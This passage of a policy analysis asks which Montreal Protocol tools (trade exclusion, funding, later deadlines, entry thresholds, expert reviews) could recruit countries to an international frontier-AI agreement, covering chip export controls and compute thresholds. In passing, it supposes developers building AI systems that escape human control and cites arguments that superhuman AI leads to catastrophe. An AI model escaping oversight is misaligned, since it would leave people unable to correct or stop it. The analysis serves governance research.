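Frontier AI has no full substitute, which makes it harder to agree how long restrictions should last. Nobody expects to bring CFCs back once the ozone layer recovers, so the Protocol does not need a test for lifting its limits. But most AI proposals plan for restrictions to end, because their supporters eventually want the benefits of advanced AI. Finke suggests that a new organisation should spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them by then, they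 could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In effect, the substitute for a system given up now would be a similar one built later, with better evidence that it was safe.

Testing requirements largely avoid the problem, since a developer whose system passes the tests can keep it. Limits on capabilities partly avoid it. Most users lose nothing if an AI can't design biological weapons, unless the same skill also helps to design medicines.

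### How much damage one outsider can do

The damage from CFCs rises roughly in proportion to the tonnage emitted. If ten countries emit equal amounts and nine stop, emissions fall by 90 per cent, and the tenth would have to increase its own emissions tenfold to cancel that cut.

An AI agreement that only some countries join could reduce the danger, as with ozone, or merely delay it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten countries each have a developer with a 10 per cent chance of building a system that escapes human control. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If nine countries stop, it falls to 10 per cent, so partial membership removes most of the danger. But if every developer that continues is bound to build such a system eventually, stopping nine of them only delays the disaster. Much of the disagreement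 about partial agreements depends on which case is closer to the truth.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, believes AI is close to the second case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore calls for strict enforcement even against countries that never agreed to the ban, a step the Protocol never had to take.

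The delay from a partial halt would depend on how far behind the most advanced country outside it is. If the United States stopped and China continued at its present pace, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about seven months, or later if they depend on learning from American models. If both stopped, the next country would probably need much longer to reach that level, especially without access to advanced chips.

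Outsiders would also face different incentives under an AI agreement. In Barrett's account of the ozone treaty, each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners. In an AI race, each competitor that stops makes an outsider's possible lead more valuable, so a trade penalty would have to grow faster than the value of that lead to produce the same tipping point.

A single country outside an agreement to limit dangerous AI abilities does the most harm if it releases its models for anyone to copy. Reporting and testing duties lose effectiveness more gradually as countries stay out. Nobody tests the models of a country outside the agreement, but tests in member countries still find faults in the models there.

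### Twenty-two years is too long

The Protocol took 22 years to reach every country, but the last accessions hardly mattered to the ozone layer. The Protocol entered into force less than sixteen months after adoption, and by June 1990 its members accounted for over nine-tenths of the market for ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined less than four years after adoption, and India less than five.

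Even these faster steps look slow beside AI, whose speed of development Finke calls unprecedented. One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose models can complete a task of one working day when governments adopt an agreement, and this length doubles every four months. If the agreement takes fifteen and a half months to enter into force, as the Protocol did, models will by then complete tasks of about three working weeks. The starting length and doubling time are invented, and success at longer tasks doesn't translate directly into danger. But negotiators could easily find that they had drafted limits for systems much weaker than the ones in use.

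Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI progress as exponential. He therefore proposes reversing the order of the ozone treaties, which began with research under the Vienna Convention and added limits later. An AI agreement would impose limits immediately and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

The same concern shapes Finke's advice on withdrawal. Parties to the ozone treaties could not begin to withdraw for several years, but he recommends letting a member of an AI agreement leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

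Delay also helped ozone negotiators, but it may not help AI negotiators. CFC substitutes improved while developing countries waited, so joining became cheaper. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware to make superintelligence easier to build, perhaps so easy within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible. An agreement that relies on monitoring large data centres would then become less effective over time.

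The French agenda cites agreements that went from a credible threat to a global treaty in less than two and a half years. The Protocol was that fast if the count starts with the report of the ozone hole in May 1985, but not if it starts with the first scientific warning in 1974.

### Whether governments agree on the harm

Governments adopted the ozone treaty before scientists fully agreed. The German research institute IDOS recalls in *World Ozone Day* that in the 1980s even the link between certain chemicals and ozone loss was unsettled. But governments knew they were trying to prevent ozone loss, and scientists could measure it.

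Supporters of an AI agreement have several harms in mind. Finke lists loss of control over AI, engineered pandemics, military instability and mass unemployment. He notes that members would have to agree on why to limit AI as well as on the goal of limiting it, and he expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers. But leading figures from both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, so there is more agreement on the worst outcome than on the details.

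Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the ozone hole, thinks people act when a crisis feels personal, perceptible and practical to solve, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Skin cancer and a hole over Antarctica met the first two conditions. For AI, the French agenda says a big warning before the point of no return is unlikely. It also warns against false alarms, since people who feared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, might have supported banning its successors, which would probably have been a mistake.

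Governments also disagree about whether superintelligence is desirable, whereas no country wanted a thinner ozone layer. Chatham House describes superintelligence as the main prize in the competition between the United States and China, because each hopes to gain a strategic advantage the other could not match. A government can fear losing control of such a system and still want to build it first.

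### Whether anyone can measure compliance

Ozone officials count the tonnes of chemicals made, imported and exported. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of computing operations used in training. This measure has practical advantages because training needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph the data centres where it happens.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposed compute thresholds for international regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals differ partly because they have different purposes, but compute is also a changing measure of danger. A tonne of halon does about as much damage one year as the next, while an operation used to train AI achieves more as algorithms improve. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with only 10²⁴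 a little over three years later. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, but an adjustment under the Protocol normally takes six months to come into effect after the parties agree on it.

A capability limit would need tests of what models can do, and these are less reliable than customs records. A model's results can change with the wording of a question, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous use. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI safety institute acknowledging that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that failing a test for a dangerous skill is fairly good evidence that a model lacks it, but passing may be weak evidence that the model has it. A model that answers biology questions well, for example, may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

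Reporting and testing duties are easier to check, since inspectors can tell whether a developer disclosed a project and allowed the tests. But they would still have to find undisclosed projects. Monitoring stations could detect the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China because the gas escaped into the air. A secret training run leaves no trace there, and a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

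## Which recruitment tools could work for an AI agreement

Negotiators could copy the Protocol's trade ban, fund and later deadlines into an AI treaty, but whether these tools would work depends partly on which countries must join. Kenya has no frontier AI developer to restrain, while companies in the United Arab Emirates are trying to reach the frontier and Chinese companies are already close to it. An agreement to halt frontier AI therefore needs China's participation far more than Kenya's, but a tool that persuades Kenya to join may have no effect on China's decision.

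### Denying outsiders chips, cloud computing and models

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members put pressure on outsiders to join because members made nearly all the CFCs, customs officers could recognise the banned goods, and a country could resume trade by joining.

AI chips meet the first of these conditions well. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) estimates that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that they use this advantage to form a club. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Most states willing to accept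 the terms could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether the club should admit only democracies.

Recognising the goods is harder. A customs officer can count chips in a crate, but a company can also rent chips in another country without moving anything across a border, so an AI agreement would have to make data-centre operators check who their customers are. Software looks much the same whichever model wrote it, so a wider ban on goods and services made with outsiders' AI would probably fail for the same reason as the proposed ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

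The Protocol also let members trade with a state that had not joined if it complied fully. AI negotiators would need a similar clause for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member and probably could not join a UN treaty.

### What American chip controls leave to offer

A penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. The United States already denies advanced chips to China, so this restriction could encourage China to join only if the United States were willing to supply the chips in return.

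The closest the United States has come to a conditional offer was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule put almost no restrictions on close allies, kept the existing ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and placed most other countries in a large middle group. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. A country in the middle group could therefore gain something by accepting conditions, as a country outside the ozone treaty could.

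The offer did not last. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives this history. Industry had different incentives in the ozone case. DuPont wanted limits that also bound its foreign competitors, whereas American chip companies lose customers when their government restricts exports.

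The rule that rescinded it also introduced a new control on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The control applies worldwide and covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Operators must add up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting 700 in each of ten linked sites.

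The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Earlier BIS guidance (BIS, 2026) had already applied the chip licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

These controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot escape them by moving its work to Malaysia. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join an agreement, because accepting limits on AI would not get them lifted.

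Since January 2026, however, BIS has considered applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access. The United States is therefore willing to allow chip sales on certain conditions, but so far these apply to particular sales, not to China's AI policy.

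Because the United States withholds so much, lifting its chip controls would be worth a great deal to China. But the United States imposed them partly for military reasons and may not want to lift them on any terms. More chips would also help China catch up quickly if the agreement collapsed. More remote computing in monitored data centres outside China, perhaps by raising the 12-million limit for members, would be a safer offer because an operator can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas chips are hard to take back once delivered.

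Trade exclusion looks more usable with countries that host data centres but do not lead in AI. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. An agreement could exempt these countries from the licence requirement if they let inspectors into their data centres. Governments seem to value membership of American-led technology groups. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But the article presents AI as a shared building project, and recruiting countries for that is easier than persuading them to give something up.

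### Home-made chips and open models

An outsider could respond to exclusion by making its own chips. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry despite the controls. The World Internet Conference report argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, which have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the risk is real. India could make its own CFCs, which helped it hold out for better terms.

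Advanced chips are much harder to make than CFCs, and a single Dutch company supplies the most important machines. Export controls on those machines are a much stronger version of the Protocol's rules against financing CFC plants abroad. Excluding non-members could therefore work for some years, but it becomes less effective as China's chip industry improves. Negotiators who want to trade access for membership would do better to make the offer early.

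Denying outsiders access to models is a weaker threat, because many developers publish weights that anyone can download for free, whether or not their country has joined a treaty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues found in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones at the beginning of 2025. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

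Members could agree to stop publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level, much as the ozone parties stopped exporting CFCs to outsiders. This would not recall models already released or bind developers outside the agreement. But open models weaken the threat to withhold chips less than the threat to withhold models, because anyone who wants to run a large model for millions of users still needs chips.

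### Putting a price on a system nobody builds

The Multilateral Fund could pay incremental costs because a factory that gave up CFCs kept making refrigerators, so accountants only had to compare the costs of two ways of making the same product.

An AI fund could use nearly the same method for reporting and testing duties. It would pay for auditors, better security, trained officials and perhaps the income a developer loses while waiting for test results, and invoices would document most of these costs.

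An agreement that halts development requires a country to give up a system that does not exist yet. A workable definition of the incremental cost might be the net value of that system, minus the net value of the best permitted alternative, plus the cost of inspections. Suppose a country planned to build its own frontier model but licenses a permitted one instead. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Own frontier model | Licensed model |
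|---|---|---|
| Value of services | $900 million | $500 million |
| Cost | $500 million | $250 million |
| Net value | $400 million | $250 million |

The country loses $150 million and pays $10 million for inspections, so it could claim $160 million. But the $900 million value of the services is a forecast about a system that nobody will build. If the government says the services would have been worth $1.5 billion, its claim rises to $760 million, and the fund has no factory records to check it against.

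This formula would also pay nothing to a country with no frontier project, even though that country gives up the chance to start one later. Governments would have a reason to announce projects just to get paid for cancelling them. The ozone fund had a similar problem with new CFC plants and eventually refused to pay for capacity installed after July 1995. An AI fund would need a cut-off date earlier than the start of negotiations.

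A fund like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could not buy China's participation in an AI agreement. Contributions to the Multilateral Fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). That is about a twentieth of Chatham House's estimate of Chinese AI investment in 2025 alone. China also wants AI for strategic advantages that have no market price.

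### Trading benefits for commitments

Most proposals avoid this calculation by offering benefits that have little to do with the recipient's costs. There are precedents outside ozone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and that the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes biodiversity agreements as deals in which developing countries supply genetic resources and receive a share of the benefits.

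O'Keefe would require the countries that gain most from AI to contribute. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the design of the offer, because many developing countries think the IAEA's programmes have delivered less than promised. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

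These aims can conflict because some AI benefits spread the capability that the agreement limits. Giving a refrigerator factory HFC equipment, by contrast, did not make it better at making CFCs. The table ranks these benefits roughly from least to most risky.

| Benefit | How far it spreads the limited capability | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for medicine, farming or teaching | Very little | Yes, if the provider runs them |
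| Money | Only if the recipient spends it on restricted technology | Future payments only |
| Online access to a general model | Users can apply its abilities within the provider's safeguards | Yes |
| Cloud computing for permitted uses | Users could train a forbidden model if the operator does not check | Yes |
| Safety tools | Some also help developers improve their models | Usually not |
| Chips | As with cloud computing, but without an outside operator | Hardly |
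| Model weights | Completely | No |

AI applications are the nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends that the United States help other countries obtain useful applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. A health ministry that can use a good diagnostic system has less reason to pay for a national model.

Computing power for permitted uses would be more valuable to local developers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes that donors and development banks help pay for it in poorer countries, giving priority to public-interest uses under clear criteria and independent review. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could check customers' computing patterns to make sure nobody is training a high-risk model.

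Safety tools are harder to classify, even though they look harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that general software for safety research may also speed up frontier development. For example, a program that tests whether a model can write malicious code is useful to an inspector, but also to a developer who wants the model to write such code better.

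*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes two ways to share access to the model itself. Users could use it directly over the internet, or the project could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would adapt it and serve local users. A transfer would give a country more independence, but a government that later left the agreement would keep the model. O'Keefe also identifies this danger and wants benefits that remain safe even if the recipient defects.

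### Whether these benefits would recruit anyone

People already have much of what a treaty could offer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) observes that markets have spread some consumer AI very widely. A government whose citizens use free chatbots may see little reason to accept inspections in return for more access to AI.

But free access has limits. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet. Prices have been falling, so subscriptions are probably a poor long-term inducement. Data centres, electricity and network connections will remain scarce for longer, and a fund could provide them only to members.

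Competition between donors is a more serious difficulty. A developing country that wanted money to replace CFCs had one main source, but a country that wants help with AI can compare offers from Washington and Beijing. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the rivalry between the two countries strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. If either country gives away the same benefits without conditions, the other cannot use them to recruit. A fund would therefore work much better if both countries belonged to the agreement and paid into it.

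Recipients also have reason to doubt the promises. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. The benefits that are safest for the provider, such as online access, are also the easiest to cut off, which would hurt a hospital that depends on a foreign model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol partly addressed this concern by stating in the treaty that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the help they received. An AI agreement could safely link reporting duties to help in the same way, but it could not let a country resume frontier training because a grant was late.

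Offering technology to a country close to the frontier is particularly risky. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with a country that is behind encourages it to race, because it has a better chance of winning. A share of AI profits would be safer. Under the "Windfall Clause", a proposal they describe, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If other countries believed the promise, they would lose less by staying out of the race, but shareholders would have strong reasons to resist paying.

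### Later deadlines for countries near and far

Ozone negotiators could give developing countries ten extra years because those countries used few CFCs, and building a CFC industry takes time. A country without large AI data centres is in a similar position when it joins an AI agreement, so it can start reporting later without doing harm.

That can change quickly. Finke reports that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt frontier data centre takes twelve months, so a ten-year delay would leave time to build ten in succession. Any delay would need a limit on how many chips a country may install while it lasts, as the Protocol limited consumption per person.

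A country just behind the leader should get no delay on the main limit. If the United States and China both agreed to stop at today's American level but China had an extra year to do so, China could close its seven-month gap and still have five months before the limit applied. Such a country could still receive extra time for duties that do not affect what it can build, such as training inspectors or publishing detailed reports.

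AI proposals more often use a compute threshold to exempt small projects permanently than give those projects more time to comply. Scholefield and colleagues note that some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model.

Exemptions and delays both risk leakage, since a developer can move to a country with lighter duties. An AI agreement could borrow from the American rule on remote access by applying a company's home rules wherever it works and counting the chips in linked data centres together, so that the company would gain nothing by moving abroad.

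### A worked example: delayed reporting for small users

As an invented example, suppose an agreement requires members to report every training run above 10²⁴ operations and bans anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁶. A "small user" country does not have to report its runs for the first five years. An H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, which is realistic, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year.

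The definition of a small user decides whether the delay is safe.

| A country is a small user if | What it could do without reporting |
|---|---|
| Its developers used less than 10²⁵ operations in the year before it joined | Build a data centre with 10,000 chips after joining and perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year |
| It uses less than 10¹⁷ operations per person a year | With 1.4 billion people, perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year |
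| Each of its training runs stays below 10²⁴ operations | Train one model in 20 stages of 9 × 10²³ operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ in total |
| It has no more than 800 chips, counting all linked data centres | Perform about 10²⁵ operations a year |

The first two definitions would let a country secretly exceed the limit that binds everyone else. The first is based only on the past. The second copies the Protocol's allowance per person, but a single training run can be dangerous whatever the country's population. Such an allowance makes some sense for refrigerators because a larger population needs more of them. The third definition treats each stage of training as a separate run, although the model keeps what it learned in earlier stages.

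Counting chips works best. With a limit of 800 chips, a country that used all of them on one model would still need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The limit is also close to the roughly 760 H200s that the American rule allows Chinese companies to use remotely.

Even this limit would become too generous if it stayed fixed. If training methods double in efficiency every year, after five years 800 chips could achieve in a year what takes 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations today. The allowance would have to halve every year to stay equally strict, and faster chips would require further cuts. The country should also have to declare its chips from the first day and give notice before it installs more. The delay would then apply only to describing individual training runs and paying for audits, which a small government is most likely to find burdensome.

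### Entry into force by market share

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of global consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined, so large consumers could ratify early without fear of acting alone. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold based on countries' shares of the world's AI chips.

The required share would have to be higher than two-thirds. Suppose the United States has 60 per cent of the chips, China 20 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent (these shares are also invented). Under a two-thirds rule, the agreement could start without China if the United States and countries with half of the remaining chips ratified it. With a threshold above 80 per cent, it could not start without both the United States and China. Each could then ratify knowing that it would have no obligations until the other ratified too.

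This also gives both countries a veto. That matters little for a halt, which would achieve much less without either of them, but it could delay a useful agreement on reporting and testing for years. For that agreement, it would be better to require a minimum number of countries. Shares would also be hard to measure, because governments may hide chips they use for military work. Sales records from the few companies that make the chips would give a reasonable estimate, at least until more countries produce their own.

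### Equal votes for payers and recipients

Donors and recipients have equal votes in the Multilateral Fund, so donors cannot easily use the money to control recipients. Dennis and colleagues fear that kind of pressure in AI, where a powerful country could threaten to withdraw benefits unless others supported its policies.

Equal voting would suit a committee that decides how to spend an AI fund. Frontier countries are unlikely to accept it for decisions about safety limits, because countries with no frontier developers could then block a change the leading countries considered urgent. The IAEA instead guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its members elect the other 22 with attention to regional balance, according to Wasil and colleagues.

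Developing countries could reasonably object that this leaves the most important decisions to the countries creating the danger. As a compromise, they could have an equal vote on benefits, and the agreement could require their consent before restricting peaceful uses of AI. Frontier countries would keep more control over limits on their own largest projects.

### Expert reviews that tighten the rules

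The Protocol's parties review its controls at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, technology and economics. According to the Stimson Center, the experts set out options without recommending policies and did not represent governments or companies. Their findings repeatedly gave the parties reason to tighten the rules.

AI changes too fast for a four-year review cycle. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have members review its compute threshold at least once a year. Even yearly reviews could be slow if members had to negotiate every change. The 1987 ozone text has a better model because its final cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could lower its compute threshold on a fixed schedule, with experts advising whether to speed up, slow down or cancel the next step.

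Governments may not trust the experts' judgement. Finke points out that a council might estimate the danger of AI differently from the governments that appointed it, or weigh unemployment and human extinction differently. Finke suggests asking experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a particular list of safety problems. Many of the people best qualified to answer work for AI companies, but the ozone panels faced this problem too. The technology panel recruited experts from industry because the newest substitutes had not yet appeared in scientific journals.

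### How the tools compare

| Tool | Condition that helped it work for ozone | Fit with AI | Most suitable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade exclusion | Members controlled the supply, and joining restored trade | Strong control over chips for now, but current American controls offer China no way to lift them by joining | Halt or capability limit, if joining brings access |
| Funding | Compliance costs had a price that donors would pay | Good for audits and inspections, poor for a frontier system that a country gives up, and too small to recruit China | Reporting and testing |
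| Sharing technology | Substitutes did not help anyone make CFCs | Good for applications and monitored computing, dangerous for weights | Capability limit |
| Later deadlines | Countries with extra time used little and expanded slowly | Safe for small users' paperwork if the agreement limits their chips, unsafe for countries close behind the leader | Reporting and testing |
| Entry into force by market share | A few large consumers needed assurance about each other | Good if the required share is high enough to need both the United States and China | Halt |
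| Equal voting | The committee was deciding how to spend money | Good for a fund, unlikely for limits on frontier systems | Any agreement with a fund |
| Scheduled expert reviews | Experts could measure the problem, and it changed slowly | Necessary, but at least yearly and with automatic tightening | Any agreement with a compute threshold |
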